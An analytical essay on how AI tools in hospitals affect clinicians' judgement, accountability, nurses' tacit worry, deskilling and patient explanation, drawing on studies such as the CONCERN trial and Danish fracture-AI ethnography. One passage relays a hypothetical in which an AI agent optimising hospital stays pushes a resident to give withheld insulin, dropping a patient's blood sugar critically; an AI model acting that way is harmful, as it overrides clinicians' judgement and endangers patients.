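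Procter and colleagues also studied radiologists trying out a program that its designers meant to replace the first of the two readers. It marked suspicious areas on the mammogram without showing why. One radiologist said a whole row of markers were "all on innocent things". Another dismissed a mark near the edge of the film as a flaw in the image, having seen the computer make that mistake before.

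A radiologist who disagreed with the program had to explain why an area it had marked was harmless. If she agreed, she still had to find the grounds for recalling the woman. A human first reader would have left her a comment, but the program only marked the area as suspicious. Procter and colleagues conclude that the program could create extra work for the remaining reader, which was a serious fault in a replacement for her colleague.

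Over time the radiologists built up what the researchers call a "biography" of the program, a working knowledge of how it tended to behave. They drew on memory and on watching the results, but had no detailed knowledge of how the program worked, so this "biography" was likely to be partial and inaccurate. The Duke nurse who thought Sepsis Watch searched for keywords also didn't know how that system worked, and had guessed.

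The program never went into use. Procter and colleagues attribute this partly to its inability to explain its marks, but it also produced many false ones, so their observations can't show whether radiologists would have needed reasons from a more accurate program. They reply that accuracy can vary between types of tumour and change over time. A screening unit could detect such differences by comparing the program's results with later diagnoses, even if the program gave no reasons. But a radiologist couldn't work out from a good error rate what to write about a particular woman.

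### Why an explanation to one user is not enough

Researchers in explainable AI usually study whether one user can understand one system. A common technique is a heat map of the parts of an image that contributed most to the result. Procter and colleagues argue that this approach overlooks much of what makes hospital staff trust a finding. A clinician who acts on a mammogram report may not read the scan as well as a radiologist, but she knows that two people read it and recorded their views, that the screening programme audits its radiologists, and that she can question the radiologist at the next meeting. Her trust depends on the organisation as well as the report.

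On this view, a heat map that satisfies the radiologist may still be useless at the team meeting, where a nurse or surgeon needs a different explanation. Even the doctor using the AI may not find its explanation helpful. *Kunstig Intelligens og sundhed* (2026), a special issue of the Danish journal *Tidsskrift for Forskning i Sygdom og Samfund*, includes a study by Gjødsbøl and Svendsen of an algorithm that sorts heart patients into five classes by their risk of dying within a year. The algorithm listed factors to explain its results, but the cardiologists regarded some of them as noise because they made no immediate sense and the doctors could not act on them. The cardiologists were used to risk scores based on known causes, whereas this one relied on correlations.

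Procter and colleagues propose turning the radiologists' informal knowledge of a program's history into a shared record. It would contain the cases the program had read, the diagnoses that later proved correct, and how staff had used the results. A doctor puzzled by an output could look up similar cases, and if she found none, she would have a reason to rely on that output less. Auditors could use the same record to check whether the program was getting worse.

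This record would give doctors better evidence than memory, but Procter and colleagues had not yet built it. They also warn that checking and auditing an AI might use up some of the resources the AI saves. The record would also show each time a doctor had disagreed with the AI. Managers in nursing homes already use alarm logs to check up on care workers, and a hospital could use this record to check up on its doctors unless it agreed limits with them.

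### Ignoring, accepting or questioning the output

Without any such record, doctors must find their own ways to test what an AI tells them. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina studied diagnostic radiologists who had to work with opaque AI results. Some ignored the results and some accepted them uncritically. Others used what the researchers call "AI interrogation practices", relating the results to their own professional judgement.

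*Before Deployment* (Nielsen, Børsen and Knudsen, 2026) reports that not everyone had the same access to ways of questioning the AI's results, and that this affected whether the AI played a meaningful part in the diagnosis. A radiologist who cannot question a result can only accept or reject it. If a colleague then asks her why, she can say only that the computer found something, or that she doesn't trust the computer. Questioning the result gives her a better reason to offer, but it takes effort that the hospital may have hoped to save.

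### Two conversations about one wrist

Emergency doctors have less time than radiologists to question an AI, but they can examine the patient. Frumer, Antonsen and Bruun studied a trial in the emergency departments in Aarhus and Horsens, Denmark, from September 2024 to February 2025. Each department tested a commercial program that draws a square around a possible fracture or dislocation on an X-ray. The researchers did 32 interviews, and one researcher spent six shifts observing in Aarhus.

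She sat with Rasmus, a newly qualified doctor who was treating a young man with a sore hand after a fall. Rasmus had found tenderness at three points, which suggests a fracture of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. This fracture is common but can be hard to see on an X-ray. He covered a corner of the screen with his hand so that he could look for himself before seeing the AI's answer. Then he called over Morten, an experienced orthopaedic surgeon. Neither of them could see a fracture and the AI had not marked one, so they agreed that it was a sprain.

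After Morten left, Rasmus opened another view of the wrist that he had forgotten about, taken specifically to show the scaphoid. On this one, the AI had marked a fracture. He phoned Morten, who asked, as he had the first time, whether the physical examination supported it. They decided to treat the wrist as broken to be safe. The man would get a cast and return in two weeks, and if the wrist was still tender, he would have an MRI scan.

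The mark probably changed the decision, since the tenderness was the same in both conversations. Yet neither doctor had to defend the AI, because they could justify the cast by the tenderness, the difficulty of seeing this fracture and the plan to check again. Their earlier agreement had been less secure than it seemed, because both doctors and the AI had reached it without the most useful image. Rasmus, who could not yet practise independently, told the researcher that the hand had now been discussed with a senior colleague, which had also been true after the first conversation.

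In another case, the AI marked a small notch in the thumb bone of a man who had been hit by a ball. The surgeon at first thought the thumb was broken. When he examined it again, he noticed a large scar, and old X-rays showed a healed fracture in the same place. The pain was also too mild for a new break, so he decided the man needed no treatment. The program does not consider a patient's history or earlier images, so the surgeon had to consider both himself before he could reject its mark. Another orthopaedic doctor compared this kind of work to fighting with an algorithm.

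Frumer and colleagues argue that the AI reduces a diagnosis that develops over time to the single question of whether there is a fracture. This helps explain why several senior doctors found it distracting while junior doctors were more positive. A junior doctor who has found no fracture may be reassured that the AI hasn't either. But when there is a fracture, she also wants to know what type it is and how to treat it, which the square doesn't show.

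Junior doctors working alone at night could use the mark as one argument for a decision, such as putting on a cast when in doubt. They could do this because a specialist compared their decisions with the radiologists' reports on the next working day, and because, as one junior doctor said, you can always cut a cast open. The supplier of one program argued that junior doctors could manage without a specialist's advice or a radiologist's report while the patient was in the department. The doctors already worked without waiting for the radiologists' reports, but losing specialist advice would matter more. Rasmus phoned Morten again because of the mark, and Morten made him relate the mark to the patient.

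The trial tracked waiting times and the number of patients called back, among other things, but did not measure how accurate the programs were, because the project group decided that a proper study would need too many resources. The ethnography therefore shows how doctors dealt with the marks but not how often the marks were right. Many doctors were confident that the AI would become almost perfect, and some expected that they could then rely on it to protect them from blame. If the AI does become that accurate, doctors may find it harder to explain why they disagreed with it.

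### Asking about disagreement before the launch

Staff at another Danish hospital raised this problem before their AI, Apollo, was in routine use. Apollo analyses MRI brain scans and flags urgent findings, such as signs of a stroke, while the patient is still being examined. Nielsen and colleagues followed the preparations from 2019 to 2024, with about 60 hours of observation and six interviews. Nielsen had worked as a project manager for Cerebriu, the company behind Apollo, which gave her unusual access but also a reason to present the project favourably. She and her colleagues nevertheless describe its failures frankly. At the first hands-on session, staff sent 11 cases to Apollo and had no results after an hour, because one type of image had not transferred correctly.

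The radiologists wanted help that did not take over their authority. One described Apollo as "an extra pair of eyes, but it shouldn't speak for us". Another asked how to trust the AI without seeing what it saw, and said a radiologist would still have to go through the whole scan. Staff also worried that somebody would always have to verify the alerts, and that others could later use the alerts to blame clinicians who had not acted on them.

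The possible outcomes for a doctor who sees a flag show why they were worried.

| | The flag proves right | The flag proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The doctor follows it** | She has little to explain. | She has to explain why she relied on a system whose reasons she could not see. |
| **The doctor sets it aside** | She has to explain why she dismissed a correct warning. | She has little to explain, but may have spent time checking. |

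A doctor who follows a wrong flag can say that she was being careful, but one who dismisses a correct flag has to defend her decision to people who already know that the patient had a stroke. If the hospital records the flags, she may also have to show that she saw this one and had a good reason to disagree. Had there been no AI, she could have missed the same stroke without going against a warning. Apollo could therefore make doctors more cautious than the evidence justifies, even if nobody orders them to follow it.

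At a planning workshop in 2023, a radiographer asked what would happen if a neurologist acted on a wrong flag, "who carries that?" A senior neurologist replied that Apollo could help them prioritise but that the decision stayed with the doctor. This didn't directly answer the radiographer's question about who would bear the consequences. Leaving the decision with the doctor seems to leave the doctor responsible for the consequences too, including those of errors the doctor had no practical way to detect. How courts and insurers treat such disagreements is a separate question.

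Nielsen and colleagues argue that a hospital has to decide whether a flag is an optional cue or one that someone must respond to. The neuroradiologist who tested Apollo thought it would be useful on busy shifts, but not when only one or two brain scans were waiting. An optional cue would suit that pattern, but the hospital would have to accept, and state in advance, that staff will sometimes not look at a flag that turns out to be correct.

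### Do doctors and AI decide together?

The neurologist's answer assumes that a decision belongs to one person, an assumption the anthropologist Roanne van Voorst (2025) rejects in *Redefining intelligence*. She argues that professionals and algorithms form a "hybrid" that makes decisions through "collaborative tinkering", in which each adjusts to the other as they work out what is best for a patient. The idea of tinkering comes from earlier research on how nurses and doctors adapt care to each patient by trying things out. Van Voorst adds the algorithm as a participant, along with the knowledge and setting that the people and software draw on.

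Van Voorst's main example is a Dutch dermatologist who uses an AI to assess photographs of moles. It rarely misses skin cancer but gives many false alarms. Van Voorst expected him to name the score at which he would act, but he told her that his work began with a high score, because he then had to find out whether the alarm was valid. After one high score, he zoomed in on the photograph and said that something was off and he wanted to see the patient in person. He could not say exactly why, and another doctor said that in such moments "you just know".

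Van Voorst studied an Estonian laboratory that researched rare diseases, where an AI searched blood samples for patterns. Staff treated its results as facts on which to base new research. They agreed that humans should supervise the AI, but none of them knew how it reached its results. The department head said, laughing, "Never trust us, always trust the machine." A drug company had funded the programmer who built the system and had asked for an algorithm to detect diseases for which it sold or was developing treatments. The staff seemed to have forgotten this or never known it. Van Voorst attended only one short meeting where staff discussed the AI's results, but what she heard in interviews and coffee breaks was consistent with it.

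Her account describes the dermatologist's work well. He would probably have reached different decisions without the AI, and the AI's score alone would not have led him to call the patient in. The claim that both sides adjust is less well supported. Van Voorst says that doctors' feedback helps improve the algorithm, but she doesn't describe how or when anyone updated it. Many doctors in the Danish fracture trial also believed that their AI learned from their decisions. But Frumer and colleagues report that neither program did, so only the doctors adapted in those departments.

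Van Voorst concludes that it is very difficult to tell exactly who made a decision and why. It is indeed very difficult to separate the influence of the AI's score from that of the doctor's experience, but it is easier to tell what the AI and the doctor each did. The AI produced the score, and the dermatologist decided to see the patient.

### Must a clinician always have the last word?

Jensen and Bjerring offer a different challenge to the idea of a single human decider. They describe a widely held "Non-Autonomous AI Principle", which says that AI for decision support should never have a clinician's authority and that a human must always be able to override it. The principle draws on respect for autonomy in medical ethics, which mainly protects patients. Some ethicists extend it to doctors, arguing that they should be free to act on their professional judgement.

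Their counterexample is Danish breast screening, which increasingly uses AI as the first reader of mammograms. The AI's assessment carries the same weight as a radiologist's, and the human second reader cannot overrule it alone. The program in the British study was meant to fill this role. Procter and colleagues thought it could not replace the first reader because it gave no reasons, but a health service has since given the role to other software.

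Jensen and Bjerring suggest two kinds of reason why people accept autonomous AI in cancer screening. Radiologists are scarce, and screening involves many images and a standard routine. Screening also puts people under emotional strain, which may explain why autonomous AI is acceptable there but not in other fields with similar shortages. Jensen and Bjerring conclude that the principle cannot apply everywhere, and that ethical rules should start from how people organise and justify care in a particular setting.

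Their example refutes the principle only for someone who already agrees that the Danish arrangement is ethical. Their case rests on policy and press documents, which are good evidence that institutions support the practice. A defender of the principle could reply that institutions sometimes support things they shouldn't, especially when short of staff. The shortage explains why a screening programme would want an AI reader, but doesn't by itself justify preventing radiologists from overruling it.

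A better argument for giving an AI equal weight in double reading is that no single radiologist had the last word anyway. In the British programme, if one reader's view was open to dispute, the two could discuss it and correct it. A radiologist paired with an AI therefore loses no power she had over her colleague, but she can no longer ask him what he saw. This matters most when the two readings differ, because whoever settles the disagreement can ask the radiologist to defend her view but may have only a mark or a score from the AI.

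### Who answers for a shared decision?

Individuals can still be accountable for a decision that none of them made alone. Van Voorst describes what produces a decision, while accountability, in Bovens's sense, concerns who must explain their conduct to whom. In the cancer team meeting, which did not involve AI, the pathologist answered for the tissue report and the clinician for the treatment. Procter and colleagues add that the meeting made everyone in the room potentially accountable for the decision.

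The same division applies to the case of the man with the sore wrist. Rasmus can answer for his examination and for forgetting one of the images. Morten can answer for agreeing to a diagnosis without asking for that image. The hospital can explain why it put the AI in the department without a study of its accuracy, and the supplier can be asked what the program was built to detect.

People can fairly answer only for what they could know and do. The Dutch dermatologist could call a patient in, so he can be expected to explain why he did or didn't. The Estonian staff could not check the patterns their AI found, so it would be unfair to blame any of them for a false one. Van Voorst argues that regulations should not name such clinicians as the human overseers, and that somebody else has to do the job. But even without knowing how to program, the staff could have asked who had paid for the system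 and which diseases it left out.

In Danish breast screening, the second reader can answer for her own reading of the mammogram, but she cannot fairly be asked to answer for an AI reading that she has no power to overrule. The people who run the screening programme decided to give the AI's reading that weight, so they should have to explain how they tested the AI, what happens when it disagrees with a radiologist, and what results would lead them to withdraw it.

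## What happens to knowledge that staff cannot put into words?

A Dutch dermatologist who thought something was off about a mole could not say exactly why, but he could still call the patient in. Nurses often have this kind of tacit knowledge about their patients. When AI takes over some of the monitoring, that knowledge can be lost because the AI may never receive it, staff may not be free to act on it, or newcomers may get too little practice to acquire it.

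### Worry as a warning sign

Hospitals have long treated a nurse's unease as information. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) note in *When Nurses Worry* that warning systems often include it as a reason to escalate care when no other sign indicates that the patient is getting worse.

In *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) reviewed 18 studies of general wards to find out what triggers this worry. They grouped the 37 signs they found into ten indicators. Many signs are easy to name, such as noisy breathing, new pain or a patient who keeps pressing the buzzer. Others would be harder to defend to a busy doctor, such as a look in the patient's eyes. In 11 of the studies, nurses knew something was wrong but could not say why. In seven, they worried before the patient's vital signs got worse.

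Five of the studies were based on calls to rapid response teams, not on nurses' accounts of how they recognised decline. None of the five listed a gut feeling, or an impression that the patient looked wrong, among the reasons for a call. Nurses may wait until they have a reason they can name, or whoever logs the call may record only that reason. Either way, an AI trained on such logs would learn little about the impressions nurses cannot put into words.

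The review lists what triggers worry but does not measure how often worried nurses are right. *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) measured this on four wards at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Nurses scored their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift and updated the score when it changed. Over 31,159 patient-shifts, the nurses identified 492 possible deteriorations. Reviewers who did not know the scores confirmed 380 of them, a positive predictive value of 77%. On an average day, 0.15% of patients needed a transfer to intensive care, compared with 5.8% after a score of 4. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the scores separated patients who would soon be transferred from the others with an accuracy of 0.92, which is better than most published early warning scores.

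These results probably overstate somewhat how well the nurses' worry predicted transfers. The nurses nearly always phoned a clinician when their worry rose, and a call can itself lead to a transfer. They could also see the patient's vital signs, so the study can't separate a feeling from ordinary analysis. But even if much of the worry came from analysis, a hospital that recorded only the vital signs would have lost the nurse's conclusion.

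### What BioButton did not measure

UC Davis Health introduced the BioButton chest sensor on its bone marrow transplant unit in 2023 and called it "transformational". Melissa Beebe, the nurse who described patients whose skin looked or felt wrong to her, told Scientific American that the hospital had presented the sensor as a way to detect bleeding in the brain early. She objected that it measured heart rate, temperature and breathing, which change late in this kind of stroke. Earlier on, a patient may be hard to rouse, slur her words or lose her balance. The sensor measured none of these signs, but a nurse could notice all three while helping the patient to the bathroom.

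The sensor never received the information, so clearer alerts would not have solved this problem. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies health algorithms at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a similar point about models that analyse medical records. The records often leave out how a patient walks or answers questions.

Beebe claimed that nurses noticed the sickest patients' decline faster than the sensor did. The hospital's reason for dropping it was narrower: its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitors. Beebe was also a union representative who had asked for a formal discussion before the launch, and she felt managers saw the nurses' questions as resistance to technology. Nobody has published a count of how often the nurses were faster, so the case shows what the sensor left out more clearly than how much the nurses' knowledge helped.

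### How CONCERN infers worry

On a paper chart, a worried nurse could circle a value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, which explains the reasoning behind CONCERN, points out that electronic records have no equally visible signal. Nurses type their concerns into comments that colleagues rarely read. CONCERN's designers therefore looked for signs of worry in how nurses use the record.

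Suppose a patient's blood pressure is normal at 10 p.m., but the nurse is uneasy, so she measures it again at 1 a.m. and 3 a.m. and adds a comment. If every reading is normal, a score based on the readings stays low, but CONCERN's model responds to the extra measurements and the unusual hours. UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study* lists another sign of concern, giving more of the patient's as-needed medicines.

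The model learned from about 217,000 hospital stays which patterns came before a death, cardiac arrest, sepsis, rapid response call or transfer to intensive care. Every hour it rates a patient's risk over the next 24 hours as low, increased or high. A green, yellow or red icon shows the rating beside the patient's name on the list that nurses and prescribers see when they log in. The icon doesn't interrupt anyone, and clicking it shows the factors behind the rating.

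CONCERN therefore detects that a nurse is worried but records little of what she has noticed, so a doctor who sees a yellow icon still has to ask her what that was. The icon may help a nurse who can't give a reason for her worry that a doctor would accept, because she can point to it. But it isn't independent evidence that she is right, since the software calculated it largely from her own behaviour.

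Epic's sepsis model has a similar circularity, which is a flaw in an alert meant to give doctors new information. CONCERN is more useful in this respect because it can bring a nurse's suspicion to a doctor who doesn't yet share it.

Nurses' behaviour also seems to contain information that the readings lack. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, compared models that predicted death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead. Their F-measure, a score from 0 to 1, is higher when a model finds more true cases and raises fewer false alarms. A model with clinical data alone scored 0.16, one with nurses' documentation patterns scored 0.19, and one with both scored 0.25. All three scores are low, but the gain from combining the data suggests that neither kind can replace the other. *Machine learning on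 asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* reports a similar gain from combining Epic's deterioration score with the messages that hospital teams send each other.

### Did CONCERN save lives?

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of the system in four hospitals in the north-eastern United States between 2020 and 2022. The researchers randomly assigned 37 units to display the icon and 37 to carry on as usual. The hospitals kept their existing rules for responding to a patient's decline. The trial excluded patients in palliative care and those with do-not-resuscitate orders.

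| First serious event | CONCERN units (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted difference in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 181 | 265 | 35.6% lower |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 24.9% higher |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower |

NEJM Journal Watch puts the benefit at one death avoided for every 250 patients. That figure comes from the raw death rates, 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% with usual care, which overstate CONCERN's benefit. By chance, the usual-care group had 12 intensive care units and the CONCERN group had nine, and patients in intensive care die more often. The 35.6% figure is adjusted for this difference.

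A further doubt is that the researchers counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event, so a patient who went to intensive care and died there a week later would not appear in the top row of the table. CONCERN units had more transfers, which could have hidden some deaths. The adjusted figures imply that CONCERN patients had roughly 100 more transfers and 100 fewer deaths than they would have under usual care. Nearly all the extra patients transferred would have had to die to cancel out the benefit, which seems unlikely, but a comparison of all deaths would be more convincing.

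CONCERN reduced length of stay by less than the researchers first reported. Their original figure was 11.2%, but a correction published in 2026 gives a ratio of 0.96, a reduction of about 4%, according to Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*. On a seven-day stay, that is about seven hours. Yin and colleagues still describe the risk of death as lower with CONCERN.

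More transfers to intensive care can mean that staff recognised problems sooner, although the increase might look like a harm. *Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI* (2026), a talk by Sarah Rossetti, who led the trial, describes 54 patients whose score had risen in the 48 hours before a transfer. Each hour of delay after the rise was associated with 28% higher odds of death. This supports the explanation that staff recognised problems sooner, but 54 patients are very few and the delays were not random. Rossetti is a named inventor on a patent application related to CONCERN.

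No other predictive system has evidence comparable to CONCERN's. When Yin and colleagues pooled trials of predictive models on ordinary wards, they found no clear effect on deaths, and plausible results ranged from a large benefit to a large harm. They excluded CONCERN from that calculation because its trial included intensive care units and reported a different kind of statistic. Their full analysis of deaths, which covered several technologies, used 13,716 observations, fewer than a quarter of the number in the CONCERN trial. A hospital therefore shouldn't expect the same benefit from another early warning system just because it also uses machine learning.

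### If AI keeps the record

CONCERN depends on nurses choosing when to measure and what to write. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti says CONCERN would not work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions. Yet hospitals want to relieve nurses of record-keeping, and Rossetti warns in her talk that AI will probably force new patterns of documentation and practice.

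If a sensor like BioButton records every patient's heart rate continuously, a patient who worries the nurse will have as many readings as one who doesn't. The record becomes fuller, but the pattern that CONCERN uses disappears. A program that listens at the bedside and writes the notes could have a similar effect if it produced a standard entry after every visit, and the icon might then stay green even when the nurse is worried.

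Automation could also make nurses' worry easier to detect in the record. Much of what nurses record is the same for every patient, such as confirming that a wristband is on, and doesn't help the model detect worry. When hospitals relaxed their documentation rules during the COVID-19 pandemic, nurses made fewer of these routine entries but kept up essential clinical ones such as vital signs. An AI that took over only the routine entries might make the nurse's own choices stand out more. Before automating any entries, a hospital would need to know which ones its warning system depends on, and it would have to retest the system afterwards.

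Nurses' charting is an uneven signal even without automation. Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins, told UCSF CODEX that charting habits vary between nurses on the same unit. On a hectic shift, staff may also enter vital signs long after taking them. According to Rossetti's slides, nurses wrote fewer comments about patients whose main language was not English. If worry often starts with what a patient says or how she says it, a language barrier could make a decline harder for both nurses and CONCERN to detect.

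Nurses who know how CONCERN works may also start to chart with it in mind. Gleason suggests that it could encourage them to show their worry through the record, and that this might be more effective. It would give nurses another way to get a doctor's attention. But if they recorded extra readings for every patient they wanted a doctor to see quickly, the icon would gradually become less informative.

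### Acting on a worry

A nurse who recognises a problem still has to get somebody to respond. On the Mayo wards, nurses phoned a clinician in 93% of cases when their worry rose to level 2 and in 98% when it rose to level 4, the strongest level. A clinician came to the bedside in only 29% and 43% of those cases respectively, though some problems could no doubt be settled by phone. No AI was involved, so a hospital can't blame software for all the difficulty nurses have in being believed.

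Douw and colleagues describe hospitals where a nurse's worry alone is enough to call the response team, and others where the patient's vital signs must also have worsened. Under the stricter rule, a nurse who already suspects that something is wrong has to wait for the vital signs to worsen before she can call. Adding an AI score to the conditions for a call would create the same problem, unless nurses could still call without one.

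AI agents that recommend or start treatment could make it even harder for staff to act on their judgement. Rossetti illustrates this with a hypothetical patient who needs insulin with a meal. The meal is late, so the nurse holds back the insulin and gives crackers, because insulin without food could lower the patient's blood sugar dangerously. The record shows a missed dose but not her reason. An AI agent tasked with shortening hospital stays detects the missed dose and advises a resident doctor to follow the protocol. The resident gives the insulin, and the patient's blood sugar falls to a critical level.

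The nurse in this example could easily have explained herself if anyone had asked. Much of what staff know goes unrecorded because they are busy, and an AI that treats a blank as a mistake can make good care look like a failure. One of Rossetti's slides lists two questions a nurse may face after something goes wrong: why she didn't use her clinical judgement, and why she didn't follow the protocol. The agent makes the second question more likely, because the record contains the protocol's requirements but not her judgement.

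### Surgical trainees with little to do

Nurses develop part of their judgement on the job. At Mayo, reviewers confirmed 68% of the deteriorations flagged by nurses with less than a year's experience and 79% of those flagged by more experienced nurses. A newcomer who meets patients mainly through a screen, as Välkky's operators did, has fewer chances to learn how a sick person looks and feels.

In *Shadow Learning* (2019), Matt Beane found that surgical trainees got less practice when surgeons used robots. He spent two years observing open and robotic surgery at five sites and interviewed people at 13 leading US teaching hospitals. In open surgery, the surgeon needs help, so a trainee starts by holding tissue out of the way and takes on harder steps as she improves. With the robot, the surgeon can do most of the operation alone from a console, so trainees often had little to do but watch.

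Only a minority of the trainees became competent, and they did it by bending the rules. They specialised in robotic surgery early and so got less broad training. They rehearsed on simulators, studied recordings, and took opportunities to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision. Beane calls this "shadow learning". Hospitals neither punished nor forbade it, so they ended up with surgeons whose training depended on practices nobody had openly approved. The patients in those poorly supervised operations bore some of the risk.

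A surgeon controlled every movement of these robots, so they were not AI. But trainees lost practice because the robots let an expert work without them, and an AI could do the same. If software reads the easy scans or answers the routine calls, a hospital saves time on the cases that beginners used to learn from. Beane's fieldwork is strong evidence of how trainees lost their part in the work, but it can't show how common the problem is in other specialties or whether better teaching arrangements have since reduced it.

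### Endoscopists after AI

Experienced doctors may also lose a skill they no longer need. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, which are growths that can become cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. In a 2025 Polish study, 19 endoscopists performed 1,443 colonoscopies without AI, some before their centres began using AI routinely and some after. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones.

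That is a drop of about a fifth, but Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats such before-and-after evidence as a signal rather than proof. Without a comparison group that never used AI, the study can't rule out other changes over the same period, such as later patients having fewer adenomas or endoscopists being busier. Sánchez concludes that existing evidence does not establish how large or lasting any harm from reliance on AI is.

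A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They measured how often an endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

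| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while it was on. Afterwards, their results were almost the same as before, after adjustment for differences between patients. The experienced group did not change significantly at any stage. Their odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish fall is equivalent to an odds ratio of about 0.73, so the Norwegian result makes a loss of that size unlikely for this group.

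But the two studies did not measure quite the same skill. In an earlier randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, much of the gain from AI was in adenomas of 5 millimetres or less. If endoscopists come to rely on AI for these, they could get worse at finding them without any change in the Norwegian measure. The Norwegian endoscopists had done an average of only about 130 colonoscopies with AI, which may be too few to form a habit.

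The Norwegian result is less reassuring for trainees than it looks. Pedersen and colleagues expected the improvement to last after they removed the AI, but it did not. Beginners might be expected to improve over many months of practice with or without AI, and the trial had no group that trained without it, so it can't show whether AI slowed their learning. Three of the seven did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the final stage, which makes their results especially uncertain.

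The studies give hospitals good reason to check whether staff are losing skills, but not to assume that they are. The Norwegian trial is better designed to test this because it followed the same endoscopists through a planned withdrawal of AI, but it involved only 13 people and one kind of task. Nobody has shown that its result applies to a nurse's sense that a patient looks wrong.

### Why unaided skill matters for accountability

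A doctor's lost skill may not matter if the AI is always available, works well and finds more than the doctor would alone, and if nobody relies on the doctor to catch its mistakes. Patients might then be better off overall, much as they are when a machine measures their blood pressure. But hospitals usually defend their use of AI by saying that a professional makes the final decision, and that defence depends on the professional being able to reach a different answer from the AI.

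Suppose an AI misses ten of every 100 tumours. A doctor who examines the images herself finds seven of those ten, so three go undetected. If her unaided skill fades and she finds only two, eight go undetected. She now disagrees with the AI less often, so a manager who looked at agreement rates would think the system was working better.

Blaming this doctor in the usual way would also be unfair, because she may have lost the ability to recognise the error through years of using the tool as her employer wanted. In that case, more of the responsibility belongs to whoever arranged her work and training without checking what she could still do alone. Rasmus protected his own judgement by covering the fracture AI's answer with his hand until he had looked for himself, but a hospital can't rely on every junior doctor to do that on a busy shift.

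Sánchez recommends measuring clinicians' performance both with and without AI. This need not require a new record-keeping system, since the Norwegian researchers did it through a national quality register that endoscopists already used. But with AI, the inexperienced endoscopists found a polyp in about eight more of every 100 patients than they had before, so a doctor practising without it may miss a polyp that they would have found with it.

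## Can patients and residents still get an explanation, and from whom?

A doctor who doubts an AI's result can discuss it with a colleague, but the patient often doesn't see the result and depends on someone to tell her about it. She may want to know that staff used AI, to understand the result, to object to it, and to reach someone who can change what happens next.

A hospital can tell patients that it used AI without giving them an explanation, a way to reply, or access to someone who can act on what they say. Suppose a clinic sends a woman a message, labelled as written by AI, telling her that her blood test is normal. She knows that AI was used, but not why a value marked in red counts as normal. If the message doesn't accept replies, she can't write back that she had stopped taking her tablets before the test. A receptionist may listen to her on the phone but have no power to order another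 test.

A patient can also get the fourth thing without the first, disclosure. In the Hart case, a physician changed the woman's treatment because Hart had objected on her behalf, though there is no sign that she knew about the alert. A patient who doesn't know about an alert can't ask anyone to question it, so disclosure is useful mainly when it helps her get the other three things.

### A prognosis on the cardiologist's screen

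In autumn 2023, hospitals in eastern Denmark began testing an algorithm that sorts heart patients into five classes by their chance of surviving a year. Most of these patients were admitted with a heart attack. The algorithm's developers trained it on data from almost 40,000 patients, and it was more accurate than the best-known risk score. Gjødsbøl and Svendsen followed the project from 2019 to 2024. Gjødsbøl also spent about 55 hours observing five cardiologists, mostly one they call Hans.

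About ten minutes after an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, the software shows the patient's survival class as a colour, from green for the best to red for the worst. It doesn't recommend a treatment. Cardiologists must still give every treatment with well-proven benefits, but they can consider the prognosis when the evidence is weaker, for example when deciding drug doses or how often to see the patient afterwards.

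Hans sometimes had to reject the algorithm's prognosis. Peter, a man in his mid-fifties, had a heart attack and then several cardiac arrests in the ambulance. The algorithm put him in the best prognosis class. Hans said this was nonsense because the algorithm had no information about the cardiac arrests, and he judged Peter's chances to be worse than average. At another hospital, a patient from Romania arrived in critical condition with no medical history in Danish records, and the algorithm put him in the best class too.

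If Peter had seen the green label on his own, it would have falsely reassured him. A list of the factors behind it would not have helped much, because the most important fact was missing from the calculation. He needed someone who knew both his case and the gaps in the algorithm's data. Gjødsbøl and Svendsen describe learning about these gaps as new work that cardiologists must now do.

The factors could be hard to explain even when the prognosis seemed right. Anders, a 72-year-old with diabetes, had lost a leg and had a long history of heart disease. Hans agreed that he belonged in the worst prognosis class, but the software listed changes in his retina as a factor that improved his chances. For another patient, having no known shoulder problems counted towards a prediction of death. These factors are only correlations, so telling a patient about them could accurately describe the calculation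 without helping him understand his illness.

Hans talked to patients about a shorter period. Arne, 65, was waiting for a heart procedure the next day. Hans asked him to report any chest pain immediately and said they would take one day at a time. He added that the situation looked promising but was serious, and that Arne would soon move to his local hospital if all went well. In the conversation that Gjødsbøl and Svendsen quote, Hans doesn't mention Arne's chances of being alive in a year.

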